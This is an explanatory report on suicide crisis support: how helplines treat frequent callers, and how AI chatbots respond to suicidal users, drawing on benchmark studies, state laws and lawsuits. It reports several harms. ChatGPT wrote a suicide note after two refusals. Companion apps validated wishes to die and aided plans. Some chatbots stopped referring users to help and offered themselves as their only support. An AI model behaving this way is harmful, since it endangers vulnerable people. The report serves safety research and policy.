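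An AI assistant could ask the question and help with the form, but a crisis service would have to accept such requests and have someone free to answer them. Going by OpenAI's estimate, 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week may be suicidal. If a service phoned all of them and reached the same share as in Houston's low-income clinics, it would have about 320,000 conversations a week, roughly twice the number of contacts 988 now handles, although ChatGPT's users are spread around the world. The real number might be much lower because people in crisis may be less willing to share their details, but even a fraction of those conversations could overwhelm a helpline that had not agreed to take part.

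An assistant can more easily remove steps for Dana. It can find a service that is open in her country, check whether that service accepts texts, and draft her first message. If she would rather phone but is afraid to, the assistant can rehearse the call with her. It might warn her that the counsellor will probably ask whether she is thinking about suicide, then let her practise an answer. This needs only words and a working link, but no study described here measured whether it leads more people to make contact.

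Having the crisis service expect the person is the hardest part to reproduce. The one-click messages that OpenAI and ThroughLine have added to ChatGPT are live, but they link to a helpline without transferring the user. OpenAI does not share the user's conversation with the crisis line, so Dana has to explain the exams, her parents and the past week again to a counsellor who knows nothing about her. Trusted Contact alerts a friend or relative rather than a service that is ready to take over.

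The assistant could write a three-sentence summary of the conversation for Dana to edit and paste into the helpline chat. She would decide what to share, and the counsellor would have some background to start from. Sending the whole conversation might reveal things she never meant a counsellor to see.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes AI companies, lists handing people over to real-world care, especially when they do not want it, as one of the industry's main challenges. A summary would not help someone who refuses to contact anyone.

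Whether an assistant can check in later depends on how the company has built it. An assistant that can send notifications could ask Dana the next afternoon whether she reached the counselling office. One that remembers earlier conversations could ask when she next writes, while one with neither feature would have no record of the conversation. The evidence for follow-up comes from human counsellors, and an automated message may not feel as caring. The assistant should also get her permission first and agree on neutral wording with her, because her parents might see the message on her phone.

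## What happens when someone keeps coming back?

Crisis services aim to get someone through one bad night, but a few people contact them every day, sometimes for years. Many services limit this contact, partly to keep lines free and partly because they worry that people will become dependent. There is hardly any evidence on whether these limits help the people they apply to. An AI assistant doesn't need to keep lines free, but the worry about dependence still applies.

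### How much of the traffic comes from a few people

*Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) analysed 411,725 calls to Lifeline, Australia's largest helpline. About 3% of callers made 60% of the calls, roughly 95 each over 18 months. The researchers counted anyone who rang at a rate of 20 calls a month for a week or more as a frequent caller, so about five calls in one week could be enough.

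Three other studies found the same pattern using different definitions. *Behavior of Callers to a Crisis Helpline* (Turkington, Mulvenna and colleagues, 2020) covers callers to Samaritans Ireland. *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines* (Mishara and Côté, 2024) gives figures for the US Lifeline. *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling* (Xu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) follows users of Open Up, a text service for young people in Hong Kong, for a year after they first wrote in.

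| Service | Who counts as a frequent user | Share of users | Share of contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeline Australia | Rang at a rate of 20 calls a month for at least a week | 3% | 60% |
| Samaritans Ireland | The 35 most frequent callers over four weeks | 0.9% | 36% |
| US Lifeline | Rang at least 30 times in October 2020 | 0.2% | 7% |
| Open Up | The 70 people who wrote in nearly every week for a year | 0.3% | 14% |

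Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. The 35 callers to Samaritans Ireland averaged 425 calls each in four weeks, or 15 a day, but many were probably redials. O'Neill, Bond and colleagues (2018), in *Data analytics of call log data to identify caller behaviour patterns*, found that 48% of calls to the same helpline in 2016 got an engaged tone. In the US data, some "callers" were services such as Skype, which can send many people's calls through a single number.

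It is unclear whether Crisis Text Line has a similar group. *Engagement with crisis text line among subgroups of users who reported suicidality* (Szlyk, Roth and García-Perdomo, 2020) examined 153,514 conversations with 122,909 people, an average of 1.25 each. That average doesn't show whether the 30,605 conversations beyond each person's first came from 30,605 people who wrote once more, or from about 300 people who each wrote another hundred times.

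### Are they in danger, or just lonely?

Some helpline workers suspect that frequent callers are bored or want company and are not really suicidal. Many frequent callers are lonely. When Pirkis's team surveyed 69 frequent callers to Lifeline Australia, 59% said there was nobody else they could talk to, and 86% said they rang regularly to let Lifeline know how they were feeling. Of the 19 who gave longer interviews, 13 lived alone and 15 were unable to work.

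But 39% of the 69 said they were in an immediate crisis, and in Lifeline's records, frequent calling was associated with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Open Up rated 17% of its 70 heaviest users as high-risk or in crisis during their first conversation, compared with 6% of people who wrote only once. The 17% is only 12 people, so it is an imprecise estimate.

Mishara, Côté and Dargis, in *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers*, conclude more cautiously that frequent callers seem to be at least as suicidal as other callers. Szlyk and colleagues found that suicidal texters described similar problems regardless of how often they had written. None of these studies gives a counsellor good reason to take a familiar caller less seriously.

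### Limits, plans and familiar counsellors

Samaritans' *Why have I been restricted from calling?* describes one of the stricter approaches. The helpline restricts a phone number after 100 calls, or 20 hours of conversation, within 30 days. The caller then hears a recorded request to contact a support team, which can suggest other services or agree on a plan for further calls. Otherwise the restriction lasts 30 days.

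Other services use gentler methods, and each has its own drawback:

| Response | Reasoning | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on calls or total hours | Frees the line and may help callers control a habit | Turns away people who may be suicidal |
| A time limit on each conversation | Shares counsellors' time more evenly | May end a conversation before the person is safe |
| A care plan that all counsellors follow | Gives the caller consistent help | Takes staff time and usually requires the caller to give up anonymity |
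| A named counsellor | Lets someone get to know the caller, who need not start again each time | May deepen dependence, and the caller misses out on other approaches |
| Regular calls from the service | Offers steady support without tying up the line | Help may not be there at the worst moment |

The capacity argument is strong. Lifeline Australia answered 83% of its crisis calls in 2014, and some of the people who could not get through may have been calling for the first time. The dependence argument is harder to assess. Samaritans' support team told one caller that people make contact more often as they come to rely on the service. More frequent contact could be a sign of dependence, but people also call more often when they are getting worse.

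*The Samaritans*, an opinion article by Hunt, describes a call to Samaritans by Helen Timson, a disability campaigner with complex post-traumatic stress disorder. She rang while grieving for her mother and feeling unsafe, and heard a recording that referred her to an office open from nine to five on weekdays. Samaritans later offered her calls at agreed times, but she refused because she couldn't predict when she would need help. She says she will never ring again.

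One account can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates the main objection to caps, which is that they may shut out people at raised risk when no other help is open. Caps also rest on the assumption that better help exists elsewhere. Mishara and colleagues point out that many frequent callers already use other services and feel that these don't meet their needs.

LifeLine International's *Frequent Caller Management* (2026), a guide for helplines worldwide, advises against punitive refusals and discretionary limits because they could be harmful. It doesn't recommend unlimited calls either. It suggests talking openly with people about how often they call, keeping each conversation to one problem, and setting realistic targets for reducing frequent use. Counsellors should still check the person's safety every time.

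#### A plan that nobody has properly tested

Pirkis and colleagues proposed combining several of these methods. Suppose Dana had texted a service every night for two months, telling each new volunteer about her exams. Under their model, she would give her name and work with one specially trained counsellor towards agreed goals. Their conversations might be daily at first, then weekly and eventually monthly. The counsellor could also work with her doctor. In an acute crisis, she could still use the ordinary service.

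This seems fairer than a cap because Dana has a say in the plan and can still reach the service in an emergency. But it would need experienced staff, and it might lead her to use both services more. Pirkis and colleagues therefore called for a randomised trial.

The evidence is limited. Two early studies found that limits or a dedicated counsellor reduced the number or length of calls, but the studies had only 14 and five participants. In a later Australian programme, 33 people were offered a series of 12 calls from trained helpers. Those interviewed were satisfied, but only 45% of participants stayed to the end, and there was no comparison group. Mishara and colleagues found too little evidence to say which approach helps frequent callers most. They also criticise researchers for focusing on whether people call less often and rarely checking whether they feel better.

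### Do the repeated conversations help?

Individual calls from frequent callers seem to achieve little. Mishara and Côté's team studied the first and last calls of the month from 105 frequent callers to the US Lifeline. Fewer callers were apprehensive by the end of a call, but nothing else changed significantly. The team also followed 24 callers through 318 calls. Three of them improved markedly, and 63% showed no noticeable change.

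The calls may be part of the reason. Counsellors expressed no empathy in 47% of the first and last calls. They treated long-standing problems as new emergencies, asking what the caller would do right after hanging up and seldom discussing the rest of the caller's life. Callers who appreciated a call often did so because the counsellor seemed sincerely interested in them. Mishara and Côté recommend letting callers stay with their favourite counsellors where possible, and not expecting quick solutions to problems that took years to develop.

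The calls may still help people who show no visible improvement. Someone with a severe long-term illness might have got worse without the calls, and the study had no comparable group who stopped calling. Samaritans Ireland (2025) reports that 89% of people who had called at least ten times felt listened to, compared with 67.5% of those who had called once. This may be because familiarity improves the conversations, or because people who felt ignored the first time did not ring again.

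### An assistant that never has to hang up

Frequent callers in Australia kept ringing because they found the calls rewarding, were isolated, could stay anonymous and had no limits on their access. An AI assistant can be even easier to reach. Dana could write to it on the bus, during a lecture and again at three in the morning without keeping anybody else waiting.

This removes capacity as a reason for limits. An assistant also doesn't get bored with a familiar story. If it remembers earlier conversations, Dana doesn't have to explain her exams again, which is one of the benefits of a named counsellor. But a counsellor who has spoken to her thirty times may realise that she is getting worse and ask a supervisor what to do. An assistant might respond kindly to each message without anyone noticing her decline.

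Companies also have different incentives from crisis services. A helpline that hears from Dana every night has less time for other people. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that the business model behind general-purpose chatbots is to keep people engaged as long as possible. She believes this is why they tend to flatter users and avoid challenging them.

Researchers have begun to study dependence on chatbots, but they don't yet know how much of the problem chatbots cause. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported on a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day also reported being lonelier and more dependent on it. The trial randomly assigned the kind of conversation and type of chatbot, but people chose how much to use it. Heavy use may therefore have made some of them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.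 The trial also did not focus on people in suicidal crisis.

#### When safeguards weaken

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. That October, the company estimated from its own tests that its newest model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations. It has since told NPR that ChatGPT is trained to recognise warning signs that emerge over time.

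Even if an assistant rarely fails, someone who keeps coming back is more likely to experience a failure. If an assistant failed in one in 20 long conversations, and each failure were independent, a person who had 30 of them would have a 79% chance of experiencing at least one failure. The real rate for ordinary users may be much lower, because companies often test their models on deliberately difficult conversations. But a test that scores each conversation separately will understate the risk to the heaviest users.

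### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a former health policy analyst, used ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. She mostly used it for everyday tasks such as finding recipes, editing cover letters and choosing a name for a puppy. She had also given it a popular prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. Months after her death, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations on Rottenberg's laptop.

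When she told Harry about her suicidal thoughts, the chatbot praised her courage and gave her a long list of suggestions, including talking to a therapist, making a safety plan and calling 988. Nobody knows whether she called. She already had a therapist, who did not know she was suicidal. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, said the chatbot should have explored why she did not want to tell the therapist or anyone else. According to her mother, Laura Reiley, the chatbot also never did a risk assessment.

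Rottenberg asked the chatbot to write a suicide note. It refused twice, then wrote one the third time she asked. NPR's account does not show whether the safeguard failed because of the conversation's length. A differently worded request might have had the same result in a new conversation. OpenAI says it has since strengthened ChatGPT's responses.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter's distress would have spilled over into her relationships, and her daughter might still be alive. That is possible, since confiding in Harry may have given Rottenberg just enough relief to keep hiding her thoughts from people who could have helped. But Reiley also describes a successful woman who was deeply ashamed of falling apart, so without Harry she might have told nobody. The case shows that someone can confide in a chatbot for months without the people closest to them knowing. It can't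 show how often this happens, or how often a chatbot persuades someone to tell another person.

### Widening the circle without ending the conversation

Crisis services want people to leave with more support than they had when they arrived, and an assistant can share that aim. The way counselors usually pursue it depends on the conversation having to end. Sam asks Dana about her sister partly because he will be gone in forty minutes. An assistant has no such time limit, so its developers would have to train it to ask, and to keep asking when Dana returns. On the tenth night, it could ask whether she has told her sister yet and, if she hasn't, what makes that hard.

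Copying Samaritans' cap would make less sense, because an AI assistant has no queue to protect and a cut-off at one in the morning could leave Dana with nobody to talk to. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that users could avoid ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature by opening another account, and Dana could easily get around a cap the same way. Her new account would have no record of her earlier conversations, so the assistant would not know to ask about her sister.

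## What do AI assistants do now when someone says they are suicidal?

Almost all AI assistants recommend outside help in their first reply, usually with a crisis line's name or number, but they do less well after that. In recent tests, many chatbots did little to calm the person or left out help that fitted the situation, and some stopped mentioning outside help as soon as the person refused it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users, so it doesn't show what people do after reading the replies.

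### Why people turn to a chatbot in a crisis

Ajmani and colleagues recruited their 53 respondents through the nonprofit Mental Health America in 2025 and asked each to describe one memorable time they had used AI in a mental health crisis. The trigger was often trouble with another person, such as a partner's affair or a family row (40%). Others described a worsening mental health condition (28%) or feeling overwhelmed by life in general (25%). Only four people said they had been actively suicidal, so the accounts are more informative about severe distress than about imminent risk.

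A third of respondents feared that people would judge them. About as many had no professional or friend they could reach at the time, and a quarter did not want to be a burden. Some could no longer talk to the person they normally would because of the crisis itself. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend who was the problem. People most often used the chatbot to vent (44%). Others wanted advice (19%), such as how to word a message ending a friendship.

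Afterwards, 60% did something that a crisis counsellor would probably have encouraged. They tried a coping exercise the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%), or talked to a friend or relative (18%). One person wrote that the chatbot had kept them going until they could ring their therapist in the morning. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, not even people whose chatbot kept recommending one.

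The 60% figure is probably too high for people in general. Every respondent had chosen to use AI and to write about it for a $50 gift card, 79% were satisfied with the conversation, and someone whose crisis ended very badly would be unlikely to answer the survey. The survey also had no comparison group, so some of these people might have called a friend anyway.

Ajmani's team also interviewed six clinicians and ten mental health advocates. Many saw writing to a chatbot as a way of seeking help, but worried that chatbots might replace human support. The researchers draw on a theory of behaviour change in which people contemplate a step, prepare for it, and then take it. On this view, Dana is contemplating getting help when she writes to an assistant at one in the morning, but she may not be ready to ring anyone. They propose that the assistant help her prepare while reducing the immediate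 danger. One advocate suggested asking whether she has a place or a person she can go to tomorrow. Another would help her list the people in her life and consider who might be supportive.

This makes sense given people's reasons for avoiding helplines, because it requires a smaller step than a phone call. But nobody has tested whether it leads more people to talk to someone.

### The first reply has improved

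In August 2025, Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues published a test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them made for mental health support. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), they rated 15 marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate. One chatbot answered a message about going through with suicide by praising the user's determination. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave phone numbers for a different country.

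First replies were much better in an audit by Nepal and colleagues, who ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general-purpose chatbots in September 2026. Each conversation began with a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. The first reply recommended outside help 99.7% of the time, and nearly all of these replies named a specific resource. About 73% also asked about the user's safety.

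The two tests can't show exactly how much chatbots improved. Most chatbots in the first test were specialist mental health apps, while the second covered large companies' general models. Nepal's team also counted whether a reply named a resource, which is easier for a chatbot than giving the right number for the user's country.

Other results suggest that the best models now handle the basics well. *K-Bench* (2026) tests 33 models on 200 simulated conversations, which cover suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and include some with no risk. The leading models scored above 95 on its combined measure of handling risk. The weaker ones varied widely in how well they explored a person's risk. Telling models to act more therapeutically mainly helped the weaker ones, and letting them reason for longer made no difference on average.

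### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Models look less impressive when clinicians specify everything a good reply should contain. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm for *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). They also approved a list of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria for each conversation, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of these lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added many of their own.

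A model's score for a conversation is the total weight of the criteria its reply met, divided by the weight of all the criteria. If the criteria for Dana's conversation were worth 80 points and the reply met criteria worth 60, the model would score 75%. Three other language models graded the replies against the criteria, and their grades matched clinicians' grades about as well as clinicians' grades matched one another.

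The best of the 25 models scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Replies that the clinicians had prepared scored 98.7%, which mainly shows that the criteria can be met. It isn't a fair measure of how a clinician would do in a live chat, because the clinicians could see the criteria and were revising a model's draft for 659 of the 718 replies.

The models were better at avoiding harmful content than at giving active help:

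| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give resources the person can use | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| State the limits of an AI | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row matters least because the software that drafted the criteria automatically included one about an AI's limits for every conversation. How often it appears therefore does not reflect clinicians' priorities. The low score for calming the situation is more worrying, because that is much of what a crisis counsellor does.

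Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources in 35.3% of conversations. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these cases. The model had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, and had named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. Usually the advice was too general or incomplete. For example, a model might give Dana the number for 988 but not address her being alone in the flat.

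Models also scored about the same whether the user was planning suicide or only thinking about it. One model sometimes returned an empty reply, apparently because of a safety filter. This happened in 34% of the conversations where the user became increasingly agitated but in fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have given the model credit for these empty replies.

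Most models could probably give the missing help. Rein's team showed 22 of the models their own reply next to one that met a criterion they had missed. For 85% of the lost points, the model did not choose the other reply as the better one without seeing the criterion, but could identify it as the one that met the criterion after reading it. Companies may be able to fix this through training, but they would first have to decide whether the clinicians are right, because the models often argued that leaving out the extra help was better.

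### When the user refuses help

A reply can give the right crisis line number and still discourage someone from saying more. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 therapists and trainees to write to one open model, OLMo-2-32b, as five fictional clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past attempt, one per message. The therapists then labelled the model's 829 replies.

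The model nearly always expressed empathy and suggested some kind of help, but only 14% of its replies invited the person to keep talking about the risk. When the message was about past self-injury, the model was only 16% as likely to give this invitation after seven messages as after the first. Each new message added a sign of risk and made the conversation longer, so the study can't show which of the two made the invitations less likely. The results may not apply to other models.

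Newer chatbots seem more willing to keep talking. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, the simulated user turned down outside help up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". All but three of the 17 chatbots offered to continue in at least 82.5% of their replies at this stage. The chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so through an average of 9.94 refusals, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. In all five cases where two versions of a chatbot could be compared, the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner.

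The chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the person's source of support. After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked about the user's safety. A crisis counsellor might say something very similar but would usually come back to who else could help, which some chatbots never did.

Chatbots need to ask about safety as well as repeat the referral. After the simulated user changed the subject to medieval history, Gemini 3.7 Flash brought up outside help again in 99.3% of conversations but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. GPT-5.6 Luna combined the two better, recommending help through about eight refusals and asking about safety in 91% of its replies after the change of subject. No chatbot in the audit combined persistence, attention to safety, honesty about its limits and questions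 about what was stopping the person from getting help.

### Kind replies that agree with the wish to die

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, do far worse. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested Character.AI and Replika alongside four general assistants. A language model played six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. The person had suicidal thoughts in half of the 960 conversations and an explicit plan in the other half. Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked the conversations for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the person, agreeing that their situation was hopeless or discouraging them from seeking care.

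| Chatbot | Conversations where it fully recognised the risk | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 83% |
| Character.AI (three characters) and Replika | 44% to 58% | 77% to 93% |

When the person had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps referred them to crisis help in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. When the person had a plan, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%. In 71% of their conversations with people who had a plan, the companion apps made suicide sound attractive, helped with the plan, or gave information about methods.

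Many of these replies were warm. Grok told the simulated widow that her thoughts of fading away were "honest, not bad", and that she could come back and talk at three in the morning. Someone in her position might find that comforting, but the reply validates her wish to die and offers the chatbot in place of other people.

In another conversation, Grok gave the 13-year-old two crisis lines and, in the same reply, told her she was allowed to wish she could vanish. Liao and colleagues argue that the crisis lines do not make up for the rest of the reply. This is a judgement built into their scoring rule, which counts harmful behaviour however much help comes with it, and they did not measure how a real girl would react. The example is also borderline, because counsellors are supposed to accept people's feelings without arguing. Telling Dana "I can see why you want this to stop" accepts her pain,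 but telling her "It makes sense to want to die" agrees with her conclusion, even if a hotline number follows.

The researchers tested the public versions of these products, which is a strength because an app can behave differently from the model underneath it. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours but did not check the labels on the transcripts. GPT-5.4 may also have rated GPT-5.5 too favourably, since both come from the same company. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.5 and Replika.

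### What the tests can't show

All of these tests stop at the chatbot's reply. If Dana were real, she might then call 988, text her sister, close the app or get angry. Nepal's scripted user refused in the same words every time, though real people often soften, explain themselves or change their minds.

Simulated users who improvise are only a partial solution. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. They mostly agreed with one another about whether the chatbot had behaved safely, and a language model's ratings using the same scoring guide agreed with theirs. But the clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, so the guide can give consistent scores to conversations that real people might never have. The researchers and raters worked for Spring Health, a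 mental health care company.

Some tests may give high scores to replies that would be hard to use in a crisis. In DistressBench, longer replies tended to score higher. The top model typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first to seventh. Some of the extra words were probably useful, since a safety plan takes space. But Dana, frightened and reading on her phone at one in the morning, might not finish a reply that long.

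Tests also miss some of what companies add to their products. Nepal's team sent messages directly to the models, without the hidden instructions, filters or helpline buttons that an app may include, so the scores may not reflect what app users would see.

Varadarajan and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that a high score predicts what happens to people at high risk. Researchers would have to contact users later, with their permission, and ask whether they reached anyone and how they were. Until then, the tests are more useful for finding dangerous replies than for choosing between two reasonable ones, because a chatbot that encourages someone's suicide plan is unsafe whatever the person does next, while it is much less certain that a chatbot scoring 88% helps people more than one scoring 80%.

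### Should the hotline message be automatic?

When someone mentions suicide, many assistants automatically give a hotline number. Supporters argue that leaving the number out would be negligent. Critics say that a number given immediately, with little else, feels like a dismissal and stops the person from saying more.

One reason to send the automatic message is that it has little downside. Dana might close the app after one reply and never see a number that the assistant was saving for later. Even if only about two in a hundred people use it, that is a lot of people across a large service. Many experts also regard leaving it out as a serious failure. Bentley and colleagues used a scoring guide that drew on clinical guidelines and comments from people who had been suicidal. Under that guide, failing to give crisis resources when they are needed has "high potential for harm". The omission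 is a real problem in the companion apps, where most conversations with suicidal users contained no referral.

There is less evidence that the message can backfire. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, one person grew frustrated with a chatbot that did little except repeat that they should ring a helpline. They went to sleep without calling. The researchers say that some other respondents also felt dismissed. These accounts show that the message sometimes backfires, but the survey can't show how often, because it covered only 53 people, few of whom were suicidal at the time.

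Varadarajan and colleagues found that people with more severe problems were less keen on an AI escalating to crisis help. This could mean that the automatic message puts off the people it is meant for. It could also reflect what Nepal and colleagues call help negation, in which people often resist help more as they get worse, so a chatbot that followed their preferences might abandon them. Both explanations fit the data. Participants in the same survey ranked honesty above warmth, so they may accept an unwelcome suggestion if the assistant is open about why it is making it.

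In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models real social media posts about suicide and self-harm. They counted a reply as a refusal if it declined to talk or gave only a referral or a disclaimer. One small model, Phi-4-mini, refused 21% to 28% of the time, depending on the set of posts, but most of the others almost never did. The researchers then gave the models a protocol, written with clinicians, for acknowledging what the person had said, checking whether they were safe and helping them find support, including crisis resources for the most serious posts. With the protocol, the models refused less often and gave fewer replies that another model rated as risky.

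Telling the models that a post was about suicide made them engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer. Detecting a crisis and engaging with it are therefore not enough without an understanding of what a good reply contains. As in the other tests, Goel and colleagues judged the replies but did not measure their effect on anyone.

An assistant can give the number early without giving it alone, which resolves much of the disagreement. The evidence against the automatic message mostly concerns replies that contain little else or repeat the same advice. In one short message, an assistant can respond to what Dana said about her exams, ask whether she is thinking of acting on her thoughts tonight, and give her the number for 988. If she says no to the number, it can ask why before mentioning it again. The scoring guide in Bentley's study supports this approach. It treats leaving out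 crisis help as much worse than repeating it, but also marks a chatbot down for robotic replies and for doing little about what stops people from seeking help.

It is still unclear whether the number should come before or after the first question. A company could test this by giving every user the number, randomly varying its position, and comparing how many people kept writing, how many opened the link, and how many said the next day that they had talked to someone.

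### What California and New York require

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 243, has required operators of companion chatbots to show users who express suicidal thoughts a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The notice must be part of a procedure for preventing suicidal content, and operators must publish details of that procedure on their websites. The law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which might include general-purpose assistants as well as apps like Replika.

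From July 2027, operators must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention every year. Each report must include how many times they showed a crisis referral in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. Operators don't have to report how many people used the referrals, so the reports won't show whether the referrals help. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

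New York's law took effect earlier, in November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service such as 988. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Unlike California, New York does not require an annual report.

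Both laws give companies a strong reason to include a crisis line, and almost every chatbot in Nepal's audit included one. But the audit can't show whether the laws caused this, because companies were also facing lawsuits and bad publicity. Nepal and colleagues point out that current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do when the person refuses to use the crisis line. A company could therefore comply by showing Dana a number, even if its chatbot said nothing useful to her for the rest of the night.

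Scienceline reports that some other states, including Illinois and New Mexico, have restricted what AI can do in mental health care. Judd and colleagues cite Illinois's ban on AI providing therapy. Such restrictions could prevent apps from posing as therapists, which is a real danger. In tests by Liao's team, a "therapist" character on Character.AI mocked a simulated middle-aged man who had just said he was suicidal. But a company that wants to avoid providing therapy might also make its assistant say as little as possible to a suicidal person. Judd and colleagues warn that a sudden withdrawal could be hazardous too.

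### Lawsuits over deaths

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information about methods, and offered to help him write a note. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had violated OpenAI's terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

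The two accounts do not entirely contradict each other. A chatbot could recommend help a hundred times and give harmful answers in between, in which case the number of referrals would be weak evidence about whether the other messages contributed to his death. Liao and colleagues tried to handle the same problem with their scoring rule, but a court also has to consider what caused the death and who was responsible. OpenAI's figure, if accurate, shows that someone can see the standard advice many times without it keeping them safe, but not whether fewer warnings or better conversations would have saved him.

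More parents have sued since. One mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) describes a parent's claim that the chatbot did not do enough to prevent their child's death. A court could accept one claim and reject the other, because causing harm is different from failing to prevent it. Companies would also need different changes to address each claim.

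In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing technology companies, announced three more cases against OpenAI in San Francisco. One accuses the company of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old. The same week, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says that many of the states' accusations resemble earlier claims against Meta that were settled in August. The claims in all these suits are allegations, and the October cases are too recent for a court to have ruled on them.
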